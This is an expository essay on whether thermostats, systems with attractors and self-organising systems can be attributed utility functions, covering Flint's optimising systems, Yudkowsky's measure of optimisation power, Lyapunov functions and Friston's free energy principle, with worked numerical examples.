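# Whether self-organising systems and agents have attributable utility functions

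## What it means to say that a system has a utility function

A utility function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes ranked higher. Decision theorists developed the idea for people choosing among goods and gambles. Biologists, physicists and AI researchers have since applied it to cells, markets, evolving populations and computer programs. When they say that a system has a utility function, they are attributing one to it as observers, and observers differ greatly in how much they mean to claim. A household thermostat illustrates the differences.

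### A thermostat and three claims

Suppose a thermostat switches a heater on when the room falls below 19 degrees and off when it rises above 21, and leaves the heater as it was between those limits. Does it make sense to say that the thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees?

The computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) considered almost exactly this device in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. This was partly a provocation, and he granted that nobody needs beliefs or goals to understand a thermostat. The number 20 appears nowhere in the device's workings. The device responds to 19 and 21 degrees, so at exactly 20 degrees the heater may be on or off, depending on which limit the room crossed last.

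Saying that a thermostat has a utility function peaking at 20 degrees could mean three different things. The representation claim is that there is a function that the thermostat's behaviour maximises. The prediction claim is that treating the thermostat as a maximiser of that function helps an observer predict what it will do. The mechanism claim is that the function is somewhere inside the thermostat, which uses it to work out its actions.

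The first question is whether a utility function can represent the thermostat's behaviour. The thermostat does not maximise the obvious candidate, which is minus the room's distance from 20 degrees. On this function, a room at 20 scores 0 and a room at 18 scores −2. When the heater is on, the thermostat keeps heating the room from 20 to 21, which lowers the score. A maximiser would switch the heater off at 20 and then keep switching it on and off to hold the room there.

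The clicking suggests a repair: charge something for each click. Suppose the room warms and cools at 2 degrees an hour, and each click costs half a point, where one point is one degree of error lasting one hour. If the room swings w degrees either side of 20, the average error is w/2. Each swing across the band takes w hours and ends in a click, which makes 1/w clicks an hour. The hourly cost is therefore

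w/2 + 0.5/w

and this is smallest when w = 1, where it comes to 1 point. Half a degree either side costs 1.25, and so does two degrees. The best band runs from 19 to 21, which is what the thermostat does, so the representation claim comes out true.

It came out true because the half-point charge was calculated from the band. This is a post hoc utility function, one built afterwards from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Other functions fit equally well. For example, scoring the square of the error and charging two-thirds of a point per click also makes 19 to 21 the best band. If the thermostat is moved to a small room that warms and cools at 8 degrees an hour, the best band under the first function becomes 18 to 22, because clicks would be four times as frequent with the old band and reducing them is worth some discomfort. But the thermostat still switches at 19 and 21. An observer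 can recalculate the charge to fit the new room, but only after the function has given a wrong prediction where the plain rule about 19 and 21 would have given the right one.

A looser attribution, such as "It keeps the room near 20", does better because it is a fair guide in both rooms. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the thermostat as a borderline case because a rule for switching the heater and a goal about the temperature describe it about equally simply. The paper's other two examples are clearer. A falling stone is better described mechanically, since Newton's laws give its path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the shape of that path unexplained. The neural network inside the Go program AlphaGo is better described by its goal of winning at Go, which takes a few words to state, because a mechanical description would be an enormous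 list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

The prediction claim requires more than accurate predictions. In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and desires above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because everybody already knew that and chose the desire to fit. Ascribing beliefs to thermostats is at least modestly useful because, as McCarthy pointed out, the beliefs stay much the same across all possible makes of thermostat, while the temperature sensors differ.

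The mechanism claim is false of the thermostat. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) shows what would make it true by ranking a series of designs. The thermostat is at the bottom, with other simple reflex systems. Next comes a robot vacuum that keeps track of where it has been, and then a robot taxi that compares routes until it finds one that reaches the destination in time. At the top is a taxi that scores each route for time, cost and comfort and takes the one with the best expected score. Only this last design has a component that corresponds to a utility function.

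The mechanism claim does not entail the prediction claim. In an example from Lionel Levine's *Math for AI Safety* (2026), a drone has the goal of delivering a pizza, but its map mislabels a highway as the address, so it sets the pizza down in traffic. An observer who knew the drone's goal perfectly but knew nothing of its map would predict the wrong landing place. The prediction claim can also hold without the mechanism claim. Economists have long used expected utility to forecast choices, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that such a forecast can be right even where the theory poorly describes the psychology behind the choices.

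If there is no 20 inside the thermostat, the appearance of a target comes mostly from outside it. Levine connects the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of the heater. When the temperature drops, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner and chills the room it was built to warm. Dennett observed that the same control mechanism, with other attachments, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test of agency, which a system passes if it would act differently if its actions had different consequences. A finished thermostat fails, but a thermostat taken together with the process that created it passes, because designers who knew of the change to the heater would have built it differently.

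### Ranking outcomes and measuring them

So far, the numbers have represented both the order of outcomes and the distances between them. The distances matter only when choices involve risk.

The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An *expected utility maximiser* is a system that always picks the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead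 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would be ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella would have an expected utility of 4 and leaving it would have 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home.

An *ordinal* utility function only ranks outcomes, so any other numbers in the same order would work equally well. An *interval-valued* or *cardinal* one also gives the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Its zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so if u is such a function, then so is a·u + b for any positive a and any b. People therefore call such a utility function unique up to scale and shift.

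Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using gambles to measure the gaps in utility between a person's options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Suppose somebody likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two. The chance of Cardiff is raised until the person is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If that happens at three in four, Bangkok lies three-quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75; with Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, it gets 4. The method assumes that people value a lottery at its expected utility, which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from axioms about preference. It doesn't allow one person's numbers to be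 compared with another's, because two people can agree on every choice, lotteries included, even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

A thermostat does nothing that corresponds to taking or refusing the Cardiff lottery. This is part of why the error and the squared error fitted its behaviour equally well. Both rank all temperatures in the same order, and its behaviour in a single room provided too little evidence to distinguish between them.

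### States, outcomes and histories

A utility function also needs a domain, the set of things to which it assigns numbers, and the choice of domain matters more than it may seem.

A *history* is the whole sequence of inputs, states and actions that a system has gone through. A *policy* is a rule for what the system would do in response to every possible sequence of inputs. The thermostat's policy is to run the heater only if the room was too cold when it was last outside the band. Applying this rule at 20 degrees requires some history as well as the present temperature, and the thermostat stores that history in the position of its switch. In the general setting that Levine describes, the utility function assigns a number to each complete history, and the agent adopts the policy with the highest expected utility over the histories that it might bring about.

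A *reward function* gives a number to each step. Adding up the rewards, often with later ones counting for less, gives a utility for the whole history. In machine learning, "reward function" usually refers to the score that engineers use to train a system, which is not necessarily the trained system's own utility function. Levine warns that a system trained on a reward often does not pursue it once in use, especially where conditions differ from training.

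A utility function over temperatures limits what an observer can claim about the thermostat, which makes the claim testable. The function rates a 20-degree room the same whether the heater or the afternoon sun warmed it, and a device that leaves a room at 15 degrees when it could easily do better would be evidence against it. The earlier repair with the clicks needed a larger domain, because a click is an event that thermometer readings don't record. A function over whole histories can fit any behaviour, since it can assign 1 to whatever the system does and 0 to everything else. Even the broken thermostat in Abel, Barreto and colleagues' *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), whose output never changes, maximises such a function.

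Orseau and colleagues define utility over histories in their general theory. In their experiments, an object moves about a grid containing four coloured balloons. For these experiments, they narrowed the domain to positions on the grid and allowed only four utility functions, each assigning 1 to reaching a particular balloon and 0 to everything else. Many paths across the grid are poor ways of reaching any balloon, so a path that fits one of the four goals is some evidence that the object has that goal.

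Requiring utility functions to be defined over states rather than histories would make the attribution testable, but it would misdescribe people whose preferences are not about states. A commenter on the forum discussion *What are we assuming about utility functions?* objected that human values concern entire world histories, and that people would prevent suffering in the past if they could. Someone who cares about keeping a promise, or about winning without cheating, also cares how a result came about.

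*Outcomes* lie between states and histories. They are the results that a chooser cares about for their own sake, such as being wet or dry. A walker can list them, but if a system cannot answer questions, the observer has to decide how to divide the possible results into outcomes. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a mouse that heads for the cheese in a maze. The mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Each goal divides the possible results differently, and the mouse's run through the maze may be consistent with all three.

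### Systems that nobody set

Someone chose the thermostat's settings of 19 and 21, and an observer can read them off the dial. Many systems to which people attribute utility functions have no designer and no settings to check. The notebook entry *Self-Organization* (1997) defines something as self-organising if it tends to become more organised when left to itself. Its parts settle into an ordered arrangement without an outside controller.

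Convection is a physical example of self-organisation. In a shallow pan over a flame, warm liquid rises and cool liquid sinks, forming a regular pattern of circulating cells. After stirring, a pattern forms again. A living example is an embryo, whose cells divide and specialise in response to the conditions around them until a body plan emerges. The review *Self-Organization and Artificial Life* (2018) includes both examples. It finds self-organisation hard to define formally because there is no agreement on what counts as a system, as organisation or as a self. It instead considers when it is useful to describe something as self-organising, which is close to the prediction claim about utility functions. But saying that the liquid ranks its pattern above others is a much stronger claim than saying that it returns to that pattern.

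People disagree about when a system has a utility function, and whether to attribute one at all. Some hold that any system with an attractor, a set of states that it moves towards and then stays near, is already optimising a target. Others treat the states a self-organising system keeps to as the ones it prefers. Biologists and economists dispute whether evolution, markets or groups maximise anything. Another argument is that agents with inconsistent preferences lose out, so capable agents must act as if they had a utility function. Critics reply that this is empty if every behaviour fits some utility function. Those who take the criticism seriously look for a stricter standard, based either on how well the function predicts the system's behaviour or on the mechanism that produces that behaviour. These camps also disagree about whether an observer can recover a utility function from behaviour,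 whether present language models choose as if they had one, and whether anyone can specify an AI system's goals in that form.

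## The view that a system with an attractor optimises a target

A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl rolls to the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, and the starting points that lead there, here the whole inside of the bowl, are its *basin of attraction*. On the most permissive view of when a system has a utility function, the marble has one, because the bottom is its target and rolling there is optimising. This view doesn't require a designer, a brain or choice, so it suits self-organising systems well.

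### Ashby's selecting machines

The idea comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control in machines and animals. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1962) argued that systems in general go to equilibrium, and that most of a system's states are not equilibria. A system going to equilibrium therefore passes from many possible states to few, leaving some and keeping others, and Ashby regarded this as selection in a purely objective sense. He rejected the often-repeated claim that machines cannot select, replying in a passage reprinted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Self-Organization* that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection".

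The premise that systems settle into equilibrium is too broad. Chaotic systems without friction can wander over nearly all their possible states and never settle, as Cosma Shalizi points out in the notebook entry *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972*. Shalizi would replace "equilibrium" with "attractor" and then work out where Ashby's results still hold.

Ashby also noticed that almost any system counts as self-organising if we call its attractor "organised", as the computer scientist Carlos Gershenson recounts in *Self-Organizing Systems* (2024). In *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, Gershenson and Francis Heylighen show how much the label depends on the observer. Their example is a system with four states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, so a fall in entropy is a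 gain in order.

| What the observer records | Entropy before (bits) | Entropy after (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | 1.72 | 1.97 |
| Only the letter | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Only the number | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Three observers watch the same system. The one who records only the letter sees it organise itself, while the other two see it become less organised.

Whether a change counts as organisation also depends on the purpose an observer has in mind. Gershenson and Heylighen use the cyberneticist Stafford Beer's example of ice cream thawing at room temperature. They describe the thaw as disorganisation, because the ice cream loses the icy consistency it is supposed to have. In *Self-Organizing Systems*, Gershenson describes the same thaw as organisation, because the ice cream becomes pleasanter to eat. In their 2003 paper, Gershenson and Heylighen conclude that self-organisation is a way of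 observing systems, and that even a gas spreading through its container is self-organising if somebody calls the uniform spread "ordered".

The paper does find something like a preference in the dynamics. Gershenson and Heylighen define a state's fitness as the sum of the probabilities of moving into it from every state, including itself. If the fitness is above 1, more transitions enter the state than leave it. Any system with an attractor favours some states in this way. But fitness would make a poor utility function. If states 1, 2 and 3 all lead to state 4, state 4 leads to state 5, and state 5 leads to itself, then state 4 has a fitness of 3 and state 5 a fitness of only 2, although the system always leaves state 4 and ends in state 5.

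### Flint's optimising systems

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gives the fullest statement of the attractor view. It defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move into a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger basin of attraction, even if something disturbs it along the way. Flint applies this definition to whole systems. When a team builds a house, the system consists of the builders, the bricks and the site together, and if someone knocks down a wall, the team rebuilds it.

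A ball in a valley qualifies as an optimising system. It can start anywhere on the slopes, and a push on the way down doesn't change where it finally rests. Carving it into a cube would change that, so the system tolerates changes of position and speed but not of shape. Flint then adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. The target and basin stay the same, but the ball now reaches the bottom even if someone puts a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts it over. The robot also introduces new weaknesses, since one flipped bit in its memory might disable it, or reverse a sign so that it carries the ball uphill.

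A tree in a sealed plot of soil and air also qualifies as an optimising system. Its target set contains every arrangement in which the tree has reached its full size, and its basin contains every arrangement with a viable tree, including a seed in the ground. If someone cuts the tree off at the base, it can sprout a new trunk. Flint finds no part of the tree that does the optimising. The DNA needs the machinery of the cell, and natural selection explains where the seed came from but does not drive this tree's growth.

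Two systems fail Flint's test. If someone nudges a satellite, it enters a slightly different orbit and stays there. If someone moves a billiard ball while others are bouncing around the table, the balls come to rest in a quite different arrangement. But the result for billiards depends on describing the outcome by the balls' positions. If we describe it by their speeds instead, the target is stillness, and the balls reach it after any opening shot and any nudge.

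Flint compares optimising systems along three dimensions:

- *Robustness* is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be.
- *Duality* is how far an observer can separate the part that does the optimising from the part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase has a high degree of duality, and a tree has none.
- *Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory cells can make the robot take the vase somewhere else. No such change will make a ball roll to a different valley floor. The tree is in between, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the DNA in all its cells at once.

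### Finding the square root of two

Flint's first example is a program that finds √2 by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. It uses gradient descent, which means that it starts with a guess and repeatedly moves the guess downhill in proportion to the slope. The slope is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.1, the program replaces each guess x with

x − 0.4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, this gives:

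- 1 − 0.4 × 1 × (−1) = 1.4
- 1.4 − 0.4 × 1.4 × (−0.04) = 1.4224
- 1.4224 − 0.4 × 1.4224 × 0.0232 = 1.4092

The true value is 1.4142. The guesses fall alternately below and above it, and each error is about 60% of the one before.

Suppose someone overwrites the guess with 1.7 while the program is running. The next guesses are 1.0948, 1.4458, 1.3936 and 1.4259, so the program recovers. Flint points out that this is unusual. In most programs, overwriting a variable partway through either does nothing, because the program no longer uses it, or causes a wrong answer or a crash.

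If someone overwrites the guess with 3 instead, the next guesses are −5.4, 53.3 and about −60,000, each correction overshooting by more than the last. Each update multiplies the guess x by 1.8 − 0.4x², and the size of this factor is more than 1 once x² is above 7. The basin therefore ends at about 2.65 in either direction, and any guess beyond that grows without limit. Some guesses inside the basin's edges also fail to reach 1.4142. A guess of 2.2 leads to −1.4142, the other square root of 2, and a guess of exactly 0 never moves because the slope there is zero.

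Flint mistakenly includes every number that the computer can represent in this program's basin. However small the fixed step size, some guesses are too large for the program to recover from. This doesn't undermine the definition, because Flint holds that every basin has an edge. But it shows that an observer who watched the program recover from several small disturbances could easily overestimate what it would recover from.

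### How small a target

Flint requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, but doesn't say how small. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) gives a way to measure this. It ranks the possible outcomes by preference, finds the fraction that are at least as good as the one achieved, and takes the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes is in the top 2/8, which gives 2 bits. If the outcomes are not equally likely, the fraction is replaced by the probability of an outcome at least that good with no optimiser present.

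This measure is hard to apply to a ball because the score depends on the baseline. A ball that settles in the lowest of 1,024 equal patches of a valley scores 10 bits compared with a patch picked at random, but 0 compared with what balls normally do in valleys. A chess player can be compared with someone making random moves, but there is no similar baseline for the ball, because we can't remove the optimisation from the valley and keep the ball. Precision is also a problem. The *Draft introduction to optimization* shows that hitting the single best point on a continuous scale scores infinitely many bits, so a ball resting at exactly the lowest point would score higher than any chess player.

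Yudkowsky avoids calling the ball an optimiser by using the term only where it improves predictions and no simpler mechanical description does as well. The term is useful when an observer can predict where a system will end up but not the steps by which it will get there. Yudkowsky accepts that this depends on the observer. A sufficiently powerful mind might not need the term even to predict people.

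A small target can also be easy to hit. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined a program that must output ten million binary digits with no two neighbours alike. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Producing a song of the same length scores less and is much harder. Yudkowsky replied that the alternating digits would also be hard for anyone who could only test whole strings and learn whether each one qualified. The task looks easy because people see the pattern at once.

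A thing does not necessarily optimise whatever would be much scarcer without it. The AI researcher Daniel Filan gives two counterexamples. Without a bottle cap, much of the water in a bottle would probably escape. Without his liver, which keeps him alive and earning, Filan's bank balance would be much lower. But it would be absurd to call the cap a water-retention optimiser or to say that the liver's goal is money.

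Flint answers that the capped bottle has no basin larger than its target. Water already inside stays there, but a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. He says the liver is a necessary part of an optimising system that consists of the person and the economy and has a high bank balance as its target. Asking whether the liver is *the* optimiser is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This is reasonable, but it changes which system the target is attributed to. People who ask whether a thermostat has a utility function usually mean the device on the wall, whereas Flint's answer concerns the device, the heater and the room together.

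### Functions that a system descends

A utility function has to grade states, but a target set only divides them into those inside it and those outside. One branch of mathematics provides a way to grade the states of systems with attractors.

The simplest case is a *gradient system*, which always moves in the direction in which some function V falls fastest. In symbols, dx/dt = −∇V(x), and it follows that

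dV/dt = −|∇V(x)|²

The right-hand side is never positive, so V keeps falling until the system reaches a point where the slope is zero. An observer can then take −V as a utility function and say that the system always moves to increase it.

Few systems move straight downhill. A ball with some speed rolls past the bottom of the valley and up the other side, so its height falls, rises and falls again. "The ball minimises its height" therefore describes where the ball stops, but not how it gets there. Its total energy, from height and motion together, never rises, because friction drains it. A function that never rises as a system runs, and that falls over time everywhere outside the attractor, is called a *Lyapunov function*.

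Every stable attractor has a Lyapunov function on its basin. In the 1970s the American mathematician Charles Conley proved a broader result, which covers any system that changes continuously and whose states form a closed and bounded space. Some states of such a system are recurrent, meaning that the system could return to them if it received arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Conley showed that every such system has a function that falls along every path outside the recurrent states and is constant on each connected family of recurrent states. This comes close to justifying the attribution of utility functions in general, at least in the sense of the representation claim.

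It is easy to describe a system with an attractor as optimising a function, because there are so many functions to choose from. Consider two cups of tea cooling at the same rate, the first x degrees above room temperature and the second y degrees above. As they cool, both x² + y² and x² + 100y² fall. Now compare a state where only the first cup is above room temperature, by 3 degrees, with one where only the second is, by 1 degree. The first function makes the first state worse, by 9 to 1, while the second function makes the second state worse, by 100 to 9. The cups cool the same way whichever function we choose, so their cooling cannot determine which state is better, let alone by how much.

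Cycles limit the attribution further. A function that never rises along a path must be constant around any loop, since it has to return to its starting value. A room with the thermostat described earlier keeps cycling between 19 and 21 degrees. Any function that never rises as the room changes must therefore have the same value throughout the cycle, so it can rank the cycle above a freezing room but cannot rank 20 degrees above 19 or 21.

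Small nudges could carry a satellite from one orbit to another and back, so Conley's function is constant over any bounded range of such orbits and ranks none of them above another. This agrees with Flint's conclusion that the satellite optimises nothing. (Elsewhere in the essay he calls a satellite's orbit a limit cycle, but it doesn't attract neighbouring paths as a limit cycle would.) Conley's function is also constant for Shalizi's wandering systems, if they stay within a bounded set of states.

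A system that cycles can even fail to minimise the function its programmer wrote down. If someone changes the 2 in the square-root program to a 3, the program should find √3, or 1.732. With the step size still at 0.1 and a starting guess of 1, it instead ends up alternating between about 1.27 and 1.97, and the function in its code, (x² − 3)², goes up on every second step. Halving the step size makes the program settle at 1.732, so even for a program this short, the written objective is not enough to predict the behaviour.

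### What the description contributes

In several replies to Flint's essay, readers ask whether his definition excludes enough. One reader proposed adding dummy variables that reset to zero at every step. Twenty dummy bits multiply the number of starting states by about a million and leave the number of final states unchanged. The system then appears to reach a much smaller target relative to the number of starting states, although nothing interesting about it has changed. The reader suggested requiring the simplest description of a system, but doubted that observers would then agree, because they may differ over what is simple.

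Another reader asked about a metal bar with one hot end and one cold end. The bar's temperature evens out, and does so again if someone reheats one end. Uniform temperatures are a tiny fraction of all possible temperature patterns, so the bar seems to be an optimising system with a uniform temperature as its target.

Flint's treatment of the universe as a whole offers a possible answer. The universe tends towards disorder, but he declines to call it an optimising system, or calls it at most an extremely weak one, because almost all of its possible states are already disordered. The same reasoning applies to the bar if one counts arrangements of its atoms instead of patterns of temperature, because almost all of those arrangements look evenly warm.

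However, a closed system described atom by atom never converges on a smaller set of states. The basic laws of physics are reversible, so two different states never lead to the same later state. A million starting arrangements of a sealed chamber become a million different later ones. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* concludes from this and the second law of thermodynamics that optimising can reduce entropy locally but never overall. Likewise, the chamber holding Flint's tree seems to converge on a full-grown tree only to an observer who follows the tree and ignores the heat spreading through the air and soil.

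I think the most serious problem for the attractor view is that it is circular. Yudkowsky's essay describes optimising as moving disorder out of the things one cares about and into things one doesn't, such as waste heat. When a person optimises, their own preferences determine which things count. A tree or a metal bar has no preferences to consult until the observer has chosen which variables to follow, but the attractor was supposed to be the evidence for those preferences.

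A third example is a galaxy with a large black hole added at its centre. Most of the stars would go on orbiting, but matter that came close enough would fall in, even if it were rearranged a little. The definition seems to imply that the galaxy is optimising for a bigger black hole, at least with respect to that nearby matter. The research wiki page *Defining optimization* accepts conclusions of this kind. It treats attractors as a boring sort of optimiser and focuses on agents as the interesting sort.

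Retargetability distinguishes optimisers from systems that merely have attractors better than basin size does. No microscopic change will give a black hole or a metal bar a new target, whereas a small turn of a thermostat's dial gives the room a new target temperature. The dial works because part of the thermostat stores the setting, so anyone who uses retargetability as the test has moved from a claim about attractors towards a claim about mechanism.

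### From a target set to a utility function

The definition also leaves out things that most people would call optimisers. One reader described an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position for as long as possible, and which drops that goal once somebody disturbs the pieces. Its basin is no larger than its target, so Flint's definition excludes it along with the bottle cap. Another reader imagined trying to travel as fast as possible. This goal has no target set, because at any speed the traveller would try to go faster. Flint noticed that his own example of a person making money also lacks a target set.

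Readers therefore proposed dropping the target set and defining an optimising system as one that increases some utility function despite disturbances. One of them added that Flint needs a ranking anyway, because without one it is unclear what moving "towards" the target means. Under the new definition, the traveller and the chess guardian would count as optimising systems. But the metal bar would still count too, because it very reliably raises its own entropy, and the cooling tea example shows that many utility functions would fit.

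These systems also probably don't need a utility function in the full sense, with meaningful distances between outcomes. One participant in the discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argued that optimising only requires an ordering of outcomes. An agent that has to choose between gambles, as in the holiday example, needs the distances too. Gradient descent never faces such a choice, because it only follows the slope.

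Another participant suggested deriving the distances from frequencies. If a ball rolling down a hill gets stuck in a large hole twice as often as in a medium one and ten times as often as in a small one, those ratios might serve as its utilities. The same participant noticed that using these utilities to measure how well the ball optimises would be circular. The utilities would also depend on where people usually release the ball. In a system constantly disturbed by noise, the effect of the starting point can eventually disappear, so that the long-run frequencies depend only on the system itself. The free energy principle starts from such frequencies.

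## The view that self-organising systems prefer the states they keep to

A healthy person's body temperature stays close to 37 degrees in summer and winter. The neuroscientist Karl Friston treats such regularities as something close to preferences, in that a system acts to bring about the states it keeps to. His theory, the *free energy principle*, covers any system that stays distinct from its surroundings and reaches a steady state. Friston argues that an observer can interpret every such system as inferring what its surroundings are like and acting to avoid surprise.

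Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle*, trace how the theory grew from an account of the brain into a much broader account of self-organisation. Its name can mislead because Friston's free energy is a statistical quantity, whereas free energy in thermodynamics is the energy available for physical work, such as moving a piston. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) points out that Friston's early writings often conflate the two.

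### Surprise and the steady state

Where the long-run frequencies of a noisy system's states settle down, they make up its *steady-state density*, an unchanging probability distribution over states. The *surprise* of a state x is the negative logarithm of its probability p(x) under this distribution:

surprise(x) = −ln p(x)

A state that the system occupies half the time has a surprise of 0.69, and a state that it occupies a thousandth of the time has a surprise of 6.91. Surprise in this sense doesn't require feeling, so the definition applies to a pan of water as well as to a person.

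Living things need a constant supply of energy to keep their steady state, so physicists call it a non-equilibrium steady state. Millidge and colleagues compare the density to an organism's phenotype, the recognisable pattern of states that makes it the kind of thing it is. The theory takes the density as given, without explaining why a system has one, and uses it to derive how the system must be moving.

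Noise alone would spread the states out for ever, so if the density is not changing, something must be pulling the system back. In the simplest case, Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, splits the average motion into two parts:

average motion = −Γ∇S + Q∇S

Here S is the surprise and ∇S is its slope. Γ is half the rate at which the noise adds variance, and Q is a matrix that turns the slope through a right angle. The first part of the motion reduces surprise, moving the system towards more probable states, and exactly offsets the spreading caused by the noise. The second part circulates along lines of equal surprise. Surprise is therefore a Lyapunov function for the average motion, and its negative is a candidate utility function.

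### Beliefs behind a blanket

Inference requires something that infers and something outside it. Friston separates the two with a *Markov blanket*, a set of states between a system's internal states and the external ones. Once an observer knows the blanket's state, learning the internal state adds no information about the external state. The blanket consists of sensory states, which internal states don't influence, and active states, which external states don't influence. For a cell, the sensory states might be those of the membrane's surface, and the active states those of the filaments beneath the membrane that change the cell's shape.

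The blanket lets an observer match the inside of a system with the outside. Suppose that when a cell's membrane is in state b, the sugar outside averages 2b and a chemical inside averages 3b. If the membrane is in state 2, the chemical averages 6 and the sugar averages 4. An observer can therefore treat a chemical level of 6 as encoding the belief that there are about 4 units of sugar outside. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution that the internal state specifies.

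Free energy measures how well such a belief fits:

free energy = surprise of the sensory state + error of the belief

The error term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoded distribution is from the correct one. It is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. For example, suppose a sensory state occurs one time in ten and has two equally likely causes, but the internal state encodes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 for them. The surprise is 2.3, the error is 0.2 and the free energy is 2.5. Correcting the encoded probabilities would remove the error, but the system can reduce the surprise only by acting to change what it senses.

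Using both methods to lower free energy is called *active inference*. In Levine's example, a creature whose target distribution is concentrated on a body temperature of 37 degrees finds cold surprising and puts on a coat.

### From frequent states to preferred ones

The steady-state density describes what a system usually does. In his 2019 monograph, Friston also uses it to specify the states that a system appears to be working towards when it selects among possible futures, and he calls it the system's "prior preferences". *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) also equates the agent's preferences with the density to which a system returns after a disturbance.

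Levine shows how to translate such a distribution into a utility function. If g is the distribution over observations that the agent would like to receive, then the utility of an observation is log g. An observation twice as probable as another under g is 0.69 units better. This gives the size of the system's preferences as well as their order, without anyone having to offer it a gamble. Any bounded utility function over observations can also be turned into such a distribution, so goals can be written as probabilities without losing anything.

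An active-inference agent values information directly, in addition to this utility. It chooses the course of action with the lowest *expected free energy*, which in Levine's version is the expected surprise relative to g minus the information the agent expects to gain. An ordinary expected utility maximiser values information only because it leads to better choices later.

The information term helps answer a standard objection that a creature avoiding surprise would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Levine agrees that this would follow if the creature measured surprise against its own predictions. It doesn't follow if the creature measures surprise against a separate goal, because a creature that wants food will find an empty room surprising by that measure, even if it predicted the room would be empty.

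In simulations, a person often writes the separate goal. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) describes an agent whose state consists of its location and its energy level. The modeller gave every state the same target probability, except for states with no energy, which got a low one. The agent's preference for not running out of energy therefore comes from the modeller. Friston describes such work as reversing the earlier derivation, since it starts with a density and works out the motion. This work can produce useful agents, but it provides no evidence that a natural system's density is its preference.

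### The same pull with different noise

A simple system shows what goes wrong when an observer reads preferences from the density. Suppose that a quantity x is always pulled back towards zero at a rate equal to its distance from zero, while noise keeps disturbing it:

dx = −x dt + noise

If the noise adds variance at a rate of 2, the steady-state density is a bell curve with variance 1, and its logarithm is −x²/2 plus a constant. At a rate of 8, the variance is 4 and the logarithm is −x²/8 plus a constant. The pull is the same in both cases under Friston's formula. In the first case, Γ is 1 and the slope of surprise is x, so the downhill motion is −x. In the second, Γ is 4 and the slope is x/4, so the downhill motion is again −x.

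The attributed preference has nevertheless changed. A displacement of 2 lowers the first system's attributed utility by 2 units and the second's by only half a unit. This makes no difference to choices between gambles, because one function is four times the other. But the scale matters in active inference, because the agent weighs its preferences against information. An agent with the first preference would refuse a detour that brings one unit of information and a displacement of 2, while an agent with the second would take it.

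With two quantities, even the ranking of states can depend on the noise. Suppose that x and y are both pulled towards zero in the same way, but the noise adds variance to x at a rate of 2 and to y at a rate of 8. The log density is now −x²/2 − y²/8. The state with x = 2 and y = 0 scores −2, and the state with x = 0 and y = 3 scores about −1.1, so the system supposedly prefers the second. If the two noise levels change places, the scores become −0.5 and −4.5, and the system supposedly prefers the first. Its response to any given displacement is exactly what it was before. (Friston assumes for simplicity that noise is equally strong in every direction, which hides this effect.)

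The steady-state density picks out a single function, whereas many functions fitted the cooling cups of tea equally well, but that function depends partly on the noise. An observer who treated it as a fixed trait of the system would make bad predictions whenever the noise changed, while the plain rule about the pull would still work, as the plain rule for the thermostat did in the smaller room.

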